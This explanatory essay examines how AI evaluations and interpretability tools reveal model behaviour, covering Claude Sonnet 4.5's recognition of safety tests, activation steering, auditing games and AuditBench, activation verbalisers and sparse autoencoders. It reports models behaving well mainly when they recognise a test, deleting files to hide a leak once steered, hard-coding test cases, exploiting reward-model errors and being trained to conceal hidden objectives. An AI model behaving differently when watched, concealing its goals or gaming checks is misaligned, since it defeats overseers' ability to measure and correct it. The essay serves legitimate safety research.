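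Another way to explain scores is to describe what the tasks require. In *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power*, Zhou and colleagues (2025) rated test questions on 18 scales for demands such as reasoning and specialist knowledge. A model's ability on a scale is roughly the level of demand at which it succeeds half the time. In a study of 15 language models and 63 tasks, the ratings helped predict whether a model would answer a new question correctly, even on unfamiliar benchmarks.

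These profiles can suggest why a model failed, for instance because a question required more knowledge than the model can usually handle. They can also help check construct validity by showing that a supposed reasoning test mostly requires knowledge. But they describe which tasks are difficult for a model, not how it gets its answers, so two networks that add perfectly using different algorithms would have the same profile.

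### Explanations that behaviour cannot separate

Cognitive scientists have long faced this problem when studying people. In *On the use of foundation models in cognitive science*, Shah, Warstadt and colleagues (2026) point out that a model can match human behaviour well on average and still fail in the few conditions that distinguish one theory from another. They recommend concentrating on those conditions and comparing several candidate models.

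Finding such conditions can be hard even in a small world. Beckmann and colleagues took pairs of routes that met at the same intersection. When they moved the destination farther away, the model's score for accepting the same onward moves fell from 0.98 to 0.17. The model may have lost its position on longer trips, but a longer trip also gives a faulty map more chances to cause an error. The activations were evidence against the first explanation, because they showed the correct shared intersection after both routes in 99.8% of conditions.

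Behavioural experiments cannot distinguish between two mechanisms that would produce the same outputs for every input and after any further training. A more practical problem is that experimenters cannot always control the suspected cause. They can change ratings to see whether these influence a shopping agent, but it is harder to find out whether a model behaves well only because it recognises a test. That requires a test the model mistakes for ordinary use, and good behaviour alone will not show whether it did.

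## Claude Sonnet 4.5 and the safety test it recognised

Anthropic ran into this problem in September 2025, while testing Claude Sonnet 4.5 before its release. The model behaved very well in tests designed to tempt it into misbehaving, but it often wrote that it was being tested. Researchers use the term "evaluation awareness" for a model's recognition that it is being tested, whether or not the model states it. Anthropic's staff could not tell from the scores how much of the good behaviour depended on this awareness, so they looked for it in the model's activations and tried to suppress it.

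### Perfect scores and suspicious answers

Anthropic's *Claude Sonnet 4.5 System Card* covers several kinds of safety test. In the largest, another Claude model played the users and simulated the tools in scenarios based on about 400 short descriptions, and a judge model scored Sonnet 4.5's behaviour. Sonnet 4.5's misbehaviour score was less than half that of Claude Sonnet 4, the best-scoring of Anthropic's earlier models.

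A smaller test used honeypots, scenarios that give a model a motive and an opportunity to do something wrong. In one, the model is a company's assistant and has been leaking the company's techniques to students. Emails in the scenario show that a compliance scan could expose the leak, and that the model could delete the files during a maintenance window without leaving a record. Sonnet 4.5 misbehaved in none of the 100 honeypots, compared with about 11% for Sonnet 4.

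But in more than 80% of the honeypots, Sonnet 4.5 also wrote that it seemed to be in a test. It made such remarks, or refused on those grounds, in about 13% of the simulated conversations. One simulated user kept stating a strong political opinion and dropping it at the first reply. After the third reversal, the model wrote that people don't change their minds like this and "I think you're testing me".

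Two outside groups also saw an early version of the model mention that it was being tested. In AISI's scenarios, it did so without being asked 16.6% of the time, compared with 3.5% for Sonnet 4 and 1.6% for Claude Opus 4.1. Apollo Research found unambiguous references to testing in 58% of cases, compared with 22% for Opus 4.1. Apollo found no strategic deception, but could not rule out that evaluation awareness was part of the reason.

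When AISI directly asked the models to distinguish tests from real use, Sonnet 4.5 did no better than its predecessors. Anthropic therefore suspects that the model could already recognise tests early in post-training, the training that turns a pretrained model into an assistant, and that this recognition later became more prominent in its thinking.

The easiest correction would be to discard every run in which the model mentions a test and score the rest. On the honeypots, that would leave fewer than 20 runs. On a set of 50 prompts about sabotaging research, it would leave none, because the model mentioned a test every time. The correction would also fail if the model sometimes recognised a test without saying so, which nobody could check from the outputs.

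### Changes in the activations during training

The researchers trained a sparse autoencoder on the middle layer of the model and compared how active its features were early in post-training and in the finished model. On the honeypots, the feature whose activity increased most was one that responds to fake or suspicious content. Features for machine-generated text, fiction, and writing about AI safety also became more active on some of the tests. The features' activity hardly changed on ordinary documents.

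The researchers measured these features on the honeypot prompts alone, before the model had written anything, so the increase could not have come from the model reading its own remarks about a test. Familiarity could still explain the increase, because Anthropic had trained the model on very similar scenarios. The researchers also chose the four features from longer lists and wrote the labels themselves, so the link to evaluation awareness was still a hypothesis.

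A second comparison used the scores that a model gives to each possible next token. The researchers exaggerated the difference between Sonnet 4.5 and Sonnet 4 with the formula

exaggerated score = new score + *α* × (new score − old score).

If Sonnet 4 gives a token a score of 1 and Sonnet 4.5 gives it 2, then *α* = 1 produces a score of 3. The exaggerated model's answers mentioned tests more often, and often earlier. One answer said that the scenario seemed designed to pressure the model, which the normal Sonnet 4.5's answer had not mentioned. This suggests that the recognition was already affecting Sonnet 4.5's scores, but not strongly enough to appear in its text.

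### Finding a direction and subtracting it

To find out whether the recognition affected behaviour, the researchers needed directions in the activations that they could suppress. They took ten from the sparse autoencoder, including the four features above and one labelled "living in a simulation or dream". They made four more from pairs of contrasting texts. One pair was "The following is a fictional scenario" and "The following is a real scenario". The researchers ran both sentences through the model, recorded the activations at the last token, and subtracted:

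*v* = activations after "fictional" − activations after "real".

If each activation had only two numbers, (5, 2) after the fictional sentence and (1, 2) after the real one, then *v* would be (5, 2) − (1, 2) = (4, 0). The second number cancels because it is the same for both sentences, leaving only the difference in the first.

The researchers steered the model during a test by subtracting *αv* from its activations at every token. Because this amount is fixed, it can do too little at one token and too much at another. With *α* = 0.5, an activation of (5, 3) becomes (3, 3), which is only halfway from the fictional level to the real one, while (1, 3), which was already at the real level, becomes (−1, 3) and goes past it.

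Because a weak subtraction does nothing and a strong one makes the model incoherent, the researchers adjusted the strength by trial and error to get the largest effect without serious damage. They left out transcripts that a classifier marked as garbled.

### Some misbehaviour returns

Suppressing any of the 14 directions made the model mention tests much less often on the honeypots. Suppressing some of them also brought back misbehaviour. The most effective raised the rate from zero to 8–9%, while most of the others raised it to 1–5% or left it at zero. As a control, the researchers suppressed ten random features at the same strength, which reduced the remarks about testing by less and produced no misbehaviour.

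| Test of Sonnet 4.5 | Mentions a test, unaltered | Misbehaves, unaltered | Misbehaves with a direction suppressed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Honeypots (100 prompts) | Over 80% | 0% | 0% to 8–9% |
| Research sabotage (50 prompts) | 100% | 0% | Up to a few percent |
| Financial crimes | 10% | 0% | 0% |

In the scenario about leaked techniques, the unaltered model refused to delete the files and promised to be open about what it had done. After the researchers suppressed a direction representing testing as opposed to conversation, the model did its routine work and then deleted the files. The unaltered model had not mentioned a test, so the change suggests that it refused partly because it recognised the test without saying so.

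The researchers then suppressed the directions in 50 of the simulated conversations. When they suppressed the feature for fake or suspicious content, the model wrote that training a system on private user data marked "do not use" broke the rules, then did it anyway. The largest effects were again greater than those of random features. In most of the new misbehaviour, the model went along with harmful instructions or leading scenarios, and it did not start pursuing harmful goals of its own.

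These experiments show the effect of altering the activations, which may differ from what the same features do normally. To check, the researchers ran an earlier version of the model ten times on each honeypot without altering its activations. Among the runs that did not mention a test, the four original features predicted misbehaviour only slightly better than chance, so they explain a small part of why the model behaved well on one run and badly on another.

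### Why 8–9% is not the true rate

Google DeepMind's interpretability team later described the case as one in which the misbehaviour rate appeared to fall to 0% but was actually roughly 8%. That figure agrees with Anthropic's, but it comes from one set of honeypots and the most effective of 14 directions. Choosing the largest of 14 results tends to exaggerate the effect. Even for that direction, nine failures in 100 prompts would be compatible with a rate of about 5% to 16% on similar prompts. The result therefore does not show that the altered model did better than Sonnet 4 on the honeypots.

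The true rate could also be higher because the suppression was partial. The model may represent a test in several ways, and subtracting one direction would leave the others. The true rate could be lower if the subtraction damaged the model's judgement. When the altered model deleted the files, it did not reason about the deletion in writing, whereas models without such interference usually do when they misbehave on these prompts. Anthropic suggests that the altered model may have been taking every available action without considering the ethics, or that its reasoning was impaired.

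The random features are good evidence that not every disturbance of this size causes misbehaviour. But their strength matched only that of the directions from the sparse autoencoder. The directions from contrasting texts varied in size, so the control is less convincing for them.

A more serious objection is that a direction can represent more than its label describes. If one represented both recognition of tests and ethical behaviour, subtracting it would cause misbehaviour even in a model that behaved the same whether or not it was being tested. Anthropic considers this unlikely because the contrasting texts do not mention good or bad conduct, but cannot rule it out. The objection seems to apply especially to the feature for fake or suspicious content, which promotes words such as "fraud". Suppressing that feature might make the model less able to notice that a request is dishonest.

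Researchers can test suppression on a model whose behaviour outside tests is already known. *Tim Hua's Shortform* describes training models to act differently when they are being evaluated. If suppression works, such a model should behave during an evaluation as it does outside one. This would still not prove that suppression works on a model that learned to recognise tests by itself.

Recognising the test probably contributed to Sonnet 4.5's perfect honeypot score, since suppressing directions related to recognition brought back misbehaviour and suppressing random ones did not. But recognition does not explain all of the improvement over Sonnet 4, which misbehaved in more than 40% of the research sabotage scenarios, compared with a few percent for Sonnet 4.5 under suppression. The gap might have been wider if the researchers had also suppressed any recognition in Sonnet 4.

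DeepMind's team also wrote that Sonnet 4.5 was deliberately choosing ethical actions to pass the test. Anthropic found no evidence that the model meant to fool the testers, though its search was far from conclusive. It suspects that noticing a test simply reminds the model of its principles. That would still be a problem for Anthropic, because the model might not get that reminder in real use.

### More realistic tests

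Anthropic concluded that it urgently needed more realistic tests. It had already begun using another model to filter out messages that made it too obvious that a simulated conversation was fake. The filter reduced evaluation awareness by about 25% and increased misbehaviour by about 5%. This agrees with the steering results, and the objection about damaged activations does not apply because the filter changed only the messages.

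Evidence from ordinary use also counts against the worst interpretation. Anthropic's staff used early versions of Sonnet 4.5 to write their own code, and a monitor that checked about a tenth of the model's actions found no more concerning behaviour than with earlier models. Mowshowitz argues in *Claude Sonnet 4.5* that recognising tests is not the main reason for the improvement. The model also improved on parts of the assessment that gave it so little context that the same situation could have come up in real use.

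It is sometimes sensible to stop relying on a test that a model recognises. Anthropic did not report full results from one set of tests for Claude Haiku 4.5, a smaller model, and the programmer Simon Willison quotes its explanation. The set had only three basic scenarios, in which a model might commit blackmail, attempt murder or frame someone for financial crimes. Haiku 4.5's output often identified these as tests, and Anthropic assumed that the model also recognised them when its output didn't mention it.

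By 2026 Anthropic was basing some simulated conversations on its employees' real programming sessions. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.8 reports that the model, when asked to rate how likely each transcript was to be artificial, easily told fully simulated conversations from real ones. It had more trouble when the test continued a real session in a working computer environment. This is encouraging, but those transcripts were almost entirely text from the real sessions, which may have made the few artificial turns at the end harder to notice. AISI found that Opus 4.8 could tell real tasks from artificial copies with 79% accuracy, up from 68% for Opus 4.7.

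There may also be a limit to how realistic a test can be. To test whether a model would help someone buy weapons-grade nuclear material, a researcher has to invent a situation in which it could, and that situation will look suspicious. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos 5 points out that a real emergency might look equally suspicious to the model. If so, the model's suspicion during the test would matter less, because it would be suspicious in the emergency too. Anthropic cannot check this without records of comparable real cases, which it does not have.

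### Unstated recognition in later models

For Claude Mythos Preview, Anthropic measured how often the model recognised a test without saying so. Its researchers used an activation verbaliser to describe the model's activations just before each reply, and a judge checked the descriptions for signs of evaluation awareness. According to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for the model, 7.6% of its turns in the simulated conversations showed recognition, and in most of those the model did not mention it. Another 9.4% were ambiguous. In about 2,700 turns from real programming sessions, the researchers found unstated recognition in only seven, about 0.3%.

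In one conversation, a simulated user of an illegal online market asked the model to buy weapons-grade uranium. The model refused, citing the dangers of nuclear proliferation, while the verbaliser described the exchange as a safety evaluation. The model may still have refused for the reason it gave, since a model could recognise a test and also have a good reason to refuse. A probe for evaluation awareness also flagged this conversation, although it agreed only weakly with the verbaliser overall.

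The researchers then suppressed three directions related to testing and monitoring in an early version of Mythos Preview. The model misbehaved moderately more often, mainly by helping more with users' harmful requests, but still less often than the unaltered Claude Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6. The effect on deception was small, and no transcript scored above 4 out of 10 for deception.

The same experiment on Opus 4.8 was harder to interpret. Anthropic found that subtracting the directions related to testing led to more deception, omissions and help with misuse, but also made the model's output measurably worse. The controls this time were directions from unrelated pairs of sentences, such as a train arriving at a station and a train leaving it. Subtracting these also increased misbehaviour, though by less, and one control reduced the model's remarks about testing about as much as the directions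 related to testing did.

For Mythos 5, Anthropic cut the strength to a tenth of what it had used on Opus 4.8, which made the damage negligible. At that strength, only one of the three directions had a clear effect. The researchers had built it from descriptions of agents that behave differently when watched, so it may represent more than recognition of a test. Some of the controls also changed misbehaviour by a comparable amount. The direction that distinguishes testing from conversation, which had made Sonnet 4.5 delete the files, had no more effect than the controls. Other researchers had found that this direction may also affect how friendly and conversational a model is, and Anthropic's own experiments supported that finding.

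So damage could explain some of the misbehaviour at the higher strength, while the lower strength had little effect. In both models, the largest effects were often cases where the model wrote in its reasoning that there was a problem and then carried on anyway. Anthropic suggests that evaluation awareness may do more to make Mythos 5 act on its concerns than to make it notice them.

Anthropic also compared three ways of measuring recognition in Mythos 5: probes, a verbaliser, and asking the model afterwards how artificial a conversation seemed. All three gave higher readings for more suspicious scenarios, which suggests they detect something real, but they agreed with each other only weakly. On tests based on real programming sessions, the probes gave about the same scores as for the sessions themselves, while the other two methods found much more recognition. The three methods may measure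 different kinds of recognition, or some may be inaccurate.

Models still commonly recognise when they are being tested. Anthropic found that Claude Sonnet 5 mentioned being tested significantly more often than earlier models, with only modest effects on its behaviour so far. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) tracks a related behaviour called verbalised metagaming, in which a model reasons in its chain of thought about how it will be graded or rewarded. OpenAI cautions that observing no failures does not establish that the model is reliable in every setting. OpenAI's system card for the next version, GPT-6.2 Astra, as quoted by Mowshowitz, reports more signs that the model recognised it was being evaluated.

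### Rates that cannot be compared

It is tempting to put these figures in order and look for a trend, but they count different things.

| Model | What the testers counted | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Transcripts with a remark about testing, or a refusal on those grounds | About 13% |
| Claude Mythos Preview | Turns with stated or unstated recognition | 7.6% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | Unprompted remarks in AISI's two sabotage tests | 26.3% and 1.2% |
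| GPT-6 Astra | Samples with evaluation awareness at high reasoning effort, in Apollo Research's tests | 41.1% |

The last figure comes from the news site Forkast.

The measured rate of recognition depends heavily on the unit counted. Mythos Preview showed recognition in 7.6% of turns, but Anthropic found unstated recognition in 28.7% of conversations and in most complete investigations, which each contain several conversations. A conversation counts if it contains even one sign of recognition, so longer conversations produce higher rates even if the model is no more likely to recognise a test in any given turn.

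AISI's two results for Opus 4.8 show that the choice of scenarios matters at least as much. Developers also keep revising their tests to make them more realistic, so a lower rate may reflect a better test. Anthropic says the exact probe results for Opus 4.8 are not comparable with those for Opus 4.7, even though the changes between them were fairly minor. Remarks about testing also depend on how much of its reasoning a model writes down. If GPT-6 Astra does more reasoning that it doesn't write down, it could recognise more tests but mention fewer.

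Steering results have the same problem, because Anthropic changed the strength, directions and scenarios between models. The smaller effect in Mythos 5 is not evidence that recognition affects its behaviour less than Sonnet 4.5's. Comparisons within one experiment, such as AISI's figures for Sonnet 4.5, Sonnet 4 and Opus 4.1, are much more reliable. Someone would have to run the same scenarios on old and new models to establish a trend, although public scenarios could end up in the newer models' training data.

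### What each kind of evidence contributed

Researchers could doubt Sonnet 4.5's perfect honeypot score without examining its activations, because the model wrote that it was being tested. Behavioural tests also gave the best evidence that the model had really improved, including its conduct in everyday programming and its better results on tests it was unlikely to recognise as tests.

By examining the model's internals, the researchers found that features related to fakery had grown stronger on the prompts themselves. This approach also let them change the suspected cause while keeping the scenario the same. They still had to count bad actions to see whether the change mattered, so the result depended on the same honeypots that the model had recognised.

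The steering results therefore gave Anthropic good reason to distrust the zero result, but no reliable number to replace it. The realism filter also gave reason to doubt the zero, without changing the model's activations, and together the two results are stronger evidence than either alone.

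## Auditing a model with a hidden objective

In an auditing game, one group of researchers trains a model to have a hidden objective, and other people try to find out what it is. Because the first group knows the objective, researchers can see which tools lead investigators to the right answer. Anthropic could not check its steering results for Sonnet 4.5 this way, because nobody knew how the model would have behaved if it had not recognised the tests.

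### The 2025 auditing game

Marks, Treutlein and colleagues ran the best-known auditing game in *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025). They trained a version of Claude 3.5 Haiku to give answers that reward models score highly, even where those scores are wrong. A reward model scores answers during training in place of human judges, so a model can exploit any errors in that scoring.

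Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), who later audited the same model in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, describe two stages of training. The model first learned from invented documents about a supposed Oxford research paper that listed 52 preferences shared by all reward models. Some were harmless, such as a liking for recipes with chocolate, but one was a dislike of advice to see a doctor. Further training taught the model to act on 47 of these preferences and to hide that it was doing so.

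This model might include chocolate in an omelette recipe, but the recipe alone wouldn't reveal why. The four auditing teams had to find the objective behind such oddities without being told what it was. Their methods included behavioural tests, interpretability tools and analysis of the training data, and three of the teams succeeded.

The three successful teams had samples of the training data as well as the model's weights. According to Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), success relied heavily on the data, and the team without it failed. The data included documents about the invented paper, so anyone who found one had most of the answer without examining the model's activations.

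The game therefore doesn't show how much looking inside the model helped the auditors. Measuring that would have required one team with the weights but no data, and another with the data but no weights. Even then, four teams would be too few, because auditors differ in skill and nobody can repeat the audit after learning the answer.

AI agents can play the same game many times, starting afresh each time. In *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents*, Bricken, Wang and colleagues (2025) let an agent chat with the model, search its training data and use interpretability tools. It found the objective in only 13% of runs and tended to get stuck on its early hypotheses. To get round this, the researchers ran many agents in parallel and pooled their findings, which raised the success rate to 42%. They had developed the agent on the same game, so these figures may overstate its ability.

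Interpretability tools and searches of the training data were both important to the agent's success, but the confound remained. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues point out that the agents succeeded with a sparse autoencoder trained on the same data as the model, and failed with one whose training data left out the invented documents. The successful autoencoder may have been little more than a way to search for those documents.

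### AuditBench

A game with one model and one objective can't show which tools work in general. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) introduces 56 models with 14 different hidden behaviours. These include flattery, a subtle preference for Russia's interests in policy discussions, and giving only positive feedback to Anthropic researchers.

Each behaviour appears in four versions of Llama 3.3 70B. Two versions learned the behaviour from conversations that demonstrated it, and two from documents that described it. The researchers then trained all the models not to confess, using a weaker method for one version of each kind and a stronger one for the other. Sheshadri and colleagues report that before this training, models taught from documents confessed on about 51% of test prompts and models taught from conversations on about 9%. The stronger method cut these rates to about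 2% and 1%.

The investigator was an agent based on Claude Haiku 4.5, which questioned a model and then submitted ten guesses. A run succeeded if any guess matched the planted behaviour. The agent ran 16 times on each model with each of 13 sets of tools, and the table gives the overall results for some of these sets.

| Tools added to ordinary chat | Successful runs |
|---|---|
| None | 35.5% |
| Special ways of prompting, with the agent writing the prompts | 34.5–35.0% |
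| Text completion, with a second model writing the prompts | 58.0% |
| User sampling, with a second model writing the prompts | 53.2% |
| Prefilling, with a second model writing the prompts | 51.6% |
| Transcripts from Petri, an automated red-teaming tool | 30.9% |
| Steering the model towards honesty | 22.3% |

The three special ways of prompting are all behavioural. Text completion drops the chat format and lets the model continue raw text. In user sampling, the model writes the user's next message, and in prefilling, the agent chooses the first words of the model's answer. These techniques barely helped when the agent had to think of its own prompts, but they worked well once a second model supplied a large and varied set of them.

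None of the five internal tools did as well. Among models with the weaker training against confession, they raised the agent's average success rate from 40.2% to 46.9% on those taught from documents and made little difference on those taught from conversations. On models with the stronger training, they lowered the agent's success rate by three to four percentage points.

Some tools worked well on particular models despite weaker average results. One model argued against AI regulation when a conversation turned to specific laws. In one version of this model, the agent found the behaviour in one of 16 runs by chatting, in eight with a sparse autoencoder and in 14 with an activation oracle, a type of activation verbaliser. However, it also found the behaviour in 15 runs when a second model wrote prompts for text completion or prefilling.

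User sampling helped the agent audit the model that praised Anthropic's researchers, but no internal tool did. With user sampling, the model wrote messages from users who said they worked at Anthropic. The agent then compared how the model treated people from different companies, and found the behaviour in 15 of 16 runs on one version and 14 of 16 on another. Three of the internal tools read activations from 50 generic prompts, which probably didn't trigger this behaviour. The choice of prompts may therefore explain some of the gap between the two kinds of tool, and a fairer comparison would apply the internal tools to the varied prompts as well.

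A tool could also produce good evidence that the agent failed to use. One model cheated on impossible programming problems by hard-coding the test cases. The sparse autoencoder found features for the input and output formats of competitive programming, but the agent kept asking general questions about puzzles and code. Steering towards honesty was harmful because it often made models admit to faults they didn't have, which led the agent to follow false leads.

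AuditBench thus scores a tool as used by one fairly small model, and a better investigator might learn more from the same evidence. The ranking may also depend on what a model is hiding. Sheshadri and colleagues mention another game, from 2025, in which auditors could not tell from behaviour alone which models were deliberately underperforming on tests.

### Training a model to describe activations

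In *LatentQA*, Pan, Chen and Steinhardt (2024) built an activation verbaliser by fine-tuning a language model on examples, each containing activations, a question about them and the right answer. To get examples with known answers, they used conversations in which the model was given an instruction, such as to talk like a pirate. A question might be about the assistant's tone. Some examples included only activations from after the instruction, so the verbaliser had to detect the instruction's effects and could not copy the instruction itself.

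Their verbaliser was trained on a narrow range of examples. Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025), in *Activation Oracles*, trained a verbaliser on about a million examples from three tasks. They kept the questions about instructions and added yes-or-no questions about texts, such as whether a film review was positive. The third task was to predict up to 20 tokens just before or after the recorded activations. Any text can be used for this task, because the text itself supplies the answer.

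An activation oracle starts as a copy of the model it will read. Its prompt contains a question and some placeholder tokens, and the researchers add a recorded activation *v* to the oracle's own activation *h* at each placeholder:

new *h* = *h* + |*h*| × *v*/|*v*|

Here |*h*| is the length of *h*. If *h* is (3, 4), its length is 5. If *v* is (0, 20), the formula shrinks it to (0, 5) without changing its direction, and the new activation is (3, 9). Recorded activations vary greatly in size, so the formula rescales them all to a size the oracle can handle.

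Karvonen and colleagues tested the oracle on 20 models that gave hints about a secret word but never said it. The oracle named the word 21% of the time, compared with 4% for the best earlier internal method. It also beat the earlier internal methods on two other tests of secret-keeping. The best behavioural method was to begin a user's message with words like "The secret is" and let the model finish it. The oracle matched or beat that method on only two of the three tests.

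Oracles can learn only from examples where researchers already know the answer. The natural language autoencoder of Fraser-Taliente and colleagues doesn't have this restriction. One model, the verbaliser, turns an activation into a few short paragraphs. A second model, the reconstructor, sees only the paragraphs and tries to rebuild the activation. Training rewards the verbaliser when the rebuilt activation is close to the original, and the researchers measure success by

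variance explained = 1 − (average squared error of the rebuilt activations) / (average squared distance of the activations from their mean).

A reconstructor that always guessed the mean would score 0, and a perfect one would score 1. The trained autoencoders scored between 0.6 and 0.8.

Paragraphs can score well without being true or even readable, so the two models could in principle invent a private code. To start them off in ordinary English, the researchers first trained both models on summaries written by Claude Opus 4.5. They later checked for a code by paraphrasing the paragraphs, shuffling their points and translating them into French. The reconstructor did almost as well as before, so most of the information was in the meaning of the words.

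### Plausible accounts that may be false

A verbaliser is a language model, so it can fluently describe things that are not in the activation. For example, it might work out the prompt from the activation and then guess what a model would probably think about it. Karvonen and colleagues tested for this by training models on facts about 100 invented people. They then gave each model a prompt containing only a name and asked the oracle about that person's favourite food or sport, so the answers were in the model's weights but not in the prompt. Oracles for three open models were right about 14% of the time, compared with about 5% for the same models without oracle training, and the oracle for Claude 3.5 Haiku was right 35% of the time. The oracles were therefore doing more than recovering the prompt, but most of their answers were wrong.

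The question can also suggest an answer. When Fraser-Taliente and colleagues asked an oracle about a model's response to a query on bypassing electronic locks, it gave a made-up explanation about how memorable a brand name was. A natural language autoencoder gets no question that could prompt this, but it still produces false details. Given a text about Korean historical records, one reported a reference to a chronicle that the text never mentioned.

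Investigators can compare such claims with the text the model was reading. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that claims about the general theme were right more often than claims about details, and that claims repeated at several neighbouring tokens were more reliable. When they deleted claims one at a time before reconstruction, removing a true claim worsened the reconstruction more on average than removing a false one, but the results were too noisy to show whether any single claim was true.

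A stronger check is to change the description and see whether the model's behaviour changes to match. When Claude Opus 4.6 was about to complete a rhyming couplet, its verbaliser's description indicated that the second line would end in "rabbit". The researchers replaced the rabbit with a mouse in the description, rebuilt both descriptions as activations, and steered the model with the difference between them. With enough steering, "mouse" and "house" replaced "rabbit" as the usual endings, though only about half of the attempts worked. This is good evidence that the description reflected a plan the model was using.

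An investigator can check an oracle's answers more easily by asking the same question several times and keeping only the answers that agree. *Confidence and Calibration of Activation Oracles* (2026) reports that this reduces made-up answers. It would not catch a mistake that the oracle makes every time. The paper also cites tests in which about half of the oracles' free-text answers were too generic to check.

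Most of these checks concern what the model was reading, which investigators can look up. They are much less informative about claims such as "the model suspects a trick", which can't be checked this way. It is also hard to interpret an oracle's failure to mention a concept. *When Activation Oracles Learn Not to Read* (2026) distinguishes whether a concept is present in the activations from whether an oracle can put it into words, and finds that fine-tuned oracles can have blind spots for particular concepts.

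### The 2025 model without its training data

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues then returned to the model whose hidden objective was to get high scores from reward models. They trained a natural language autoencoder on general text, without the documents about the invented paper. An agent based on Claude Sonnet 4.6 had to discover that the model had learned that its odd habits exploited errors in reward models.

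Agents with the autoencoder managed this in some runs without access to the training data. In a typical success, the agent asked for a recipe, noticed that it included chocolate, and read descriptions listing this as a known bias of reward models. A sparse autoencoder trained on the same general text did not reliably help. The successful runs are the closest anyone has come to removing the confound in the original game, because the agents could not have found the answer in a document.

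The autoencoder still had some help in this test. Its verbaliser began as a copy of the audited model, so its weights already contained knowledge of the invented paper, and it might have mentioned the paper without using the activations. However, verbalisers trained at a later layer did not mention reward models, which suggests that the activations mattered. The choice of layer also helped. The researchers picked the successful one because earlier work had found a feature for reward-model bias there, and someone auditing an unfamiliar model would not have that information.

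The results also show that training data is valuable to an auditor who searches the right part of it. Agents that could search only the pretraining data often found the invented paper almost at once, and the autoencoder gave them no advantage. Agents with all the training data did worse because they mostly searched the later stages of training, where they expected to find the cause. The autoencoder helped these agents find the reason behind the model's odd habits, but it did not help agents find more of those habits.

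### Planted and natural objectives

Researchers plant the objective in an auditing game so that they can check the auditors' answers, but a planted objective may be unusually easy to find. Sheshadri and colleagues warn that fine-tuning a model for one behaviour changes a small and readable part of its activations, while a fault that develops during ordinary training may be spread more widely. Karvonen and colleagues tried to reduce this problem by mixing ordinary conversations into the training of their test models, but they still describe their tests as simplified and narrow.

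Training a model on written descriptions of its objective may help the auditor even more. The 2025 model was trained on documents that gave its objective a name and a history, which makes the objective easier to report for a verbaliser, a tool that describes activations in words. A model that learned to exploit its reward model by trial and error might have no such concept to report. AuditBench gives some support to this worry. The internal tools helped with models trained on documents but hardly at all with models trained on examples, a method closer to ordinary training.

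Planted objectives may be harder to find in one respect, because the researchers trained these models not to confess. Developers have no reason to do that deliberately in ordinary training. It is therefore unclear whether AuditBench's success rates are higher or lower than they would be for real models.

Faults that ordinary training is known to have caused would be a better test, and a few exist. Early versions of Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English prompts in another language. A verbaliser's output suggested that the model had inferred that the user was a foreign speaker, and Anthropic's researchers then found faulty training data in which someone had translated the prompts into English but not the answers. The data confirmed the explanation, but one success that researchers chose to publish is weak evidence of how often verbalisers mislead.

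### Testing the tools that explain

People can test an explanatory tool as they test a model, by giving it problems with known answers and counting how many it gets right. Barez and colleagues call for standard evaluation of claims about mechanisms and propose five dimensions for judging them. But tests with known answers can have the same faults as SWE-bench Verified, including contamination. To avoid contamination, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues chose Sonnet 4.6 as their auditor because it lacked information about the paper on the 2025 game.

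AuditBench can reward a tool that finds faults everywhere, because all 56 of its models have a hidden behavior and the agent isn't penalized for nine wrong guesses if the tenth is right. A developer deciding whether to release a model also needs to know how often the tool raises a false alarm.

*Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur* (Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues, 2026) describes a blind auditing game that used only behavioural evidence. The game included three models trained to sabotage Anthropic's work, but not to hide it, and two harmless models. A human auditor working with an automated one identified all five correctly within two hours. The automated auditor's own report and scores revealed only one saboteur. It had recorded clear evidence against the other two, but averaging across about 2,100 transcripts obscured it.

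False alarms become a bigger problem when developers train auditors to do well on such tests. In *Training Alignment Auditors via Reinforcement Learning*, Rosu and Wang (2026) first rewarded an auditor either for producing alarming transcripts or for identifying a planted behaviour. The auditor learned to manufacture alarming findings, or to announce conclusions it had not established. Having a judge compare pairs of investigations worked better, but they also had to include models with nothing planted in them to keep false alarms rare.

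## Sparse autoencoders and the dispute over how much can be explained

The sparse autoencoder was one of the internal tools that gave little help to the agents in AuditBench. Many interpretability researchers had expected more of it because it seemed to solve the main problem in understanding a large network, that they couldn't interpret most of its neurons. Tests at Google DeepMind lowered those expectations in 2025. In October 2026, an essay from Goodfire went further and argued that researchers had misread the neurons to begin with.

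### Why a neuron might respond to unrelated things

The best-known polysemantic neuron, meaning one that responds to unrelated things, is in InceptionV1, an early image-recognition model. It responds to both cat faces and the fronts of cars. For years, researchers' leading explanation for such neurons was superposition, which *Superposition is not just neuron polysemanticity* defines as a network representing more features than it has neurons, in directions almost at right angles to each other.

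A list of *n* numbers has room for only *n* directions at exact right angles, but a long list has room for many more if the angles can be slightly off. Directions that aren't at exact right angles partly overlap, which causes errors when several features are active at once. The arrangement therefore works best for sparse features, which are active on only a small fraction of inputs.

Suppose a layer has two neurons and must represent three subjects. It represents contracts with the direction (1, 0), recipes with (0, 1) and chess with (0.6, 0.8). The first neuron responds to contracts and chess, and the second to recipes and chess. A text about contracts might produce the activation (5, 0). If a later layer computes how far this activation points along the chess direction, it gets 0.6 × 5 = 3, although the text never mentions chess. Researchers call this false signal interference. With thousands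 of neurons, the directions can be much closer to perpendicular, which makes the interference weaker.

A polysemantic neuron is not proof of superposition, because neurons can also be polysemantic when a network has enough neurons for the subjects it represents. If the same layer represented only two subjects, in the directions (0.6, 0.8) and (0.8, −0.6), the directions would be at right angles, but both neurons would still respond to both subjects.

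### How a sparse autoencoder separates features

If directions carry the meaning, researchers need a way to find them. A sparse autoencoder does this with a method that, as Barez and colleagues point out, comes from decades of earlier work on sparse coding. It takes an activation *x* and gives each of its features a strength *f*, which is zero or positive. It then rebuilds the activation by adding up the features' directions *d*, each multiplied by its strength:

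rebuilt *x* = *f*₁*d*₁ + *f*₂*d*₂ + …

Leaving out some constants, training adjusts the directions and the rule for computing the strengths so as to reduce

loss = |*x* − rebuilt *x*|² + *λ*(*f*₁ + *f*₂ + …).

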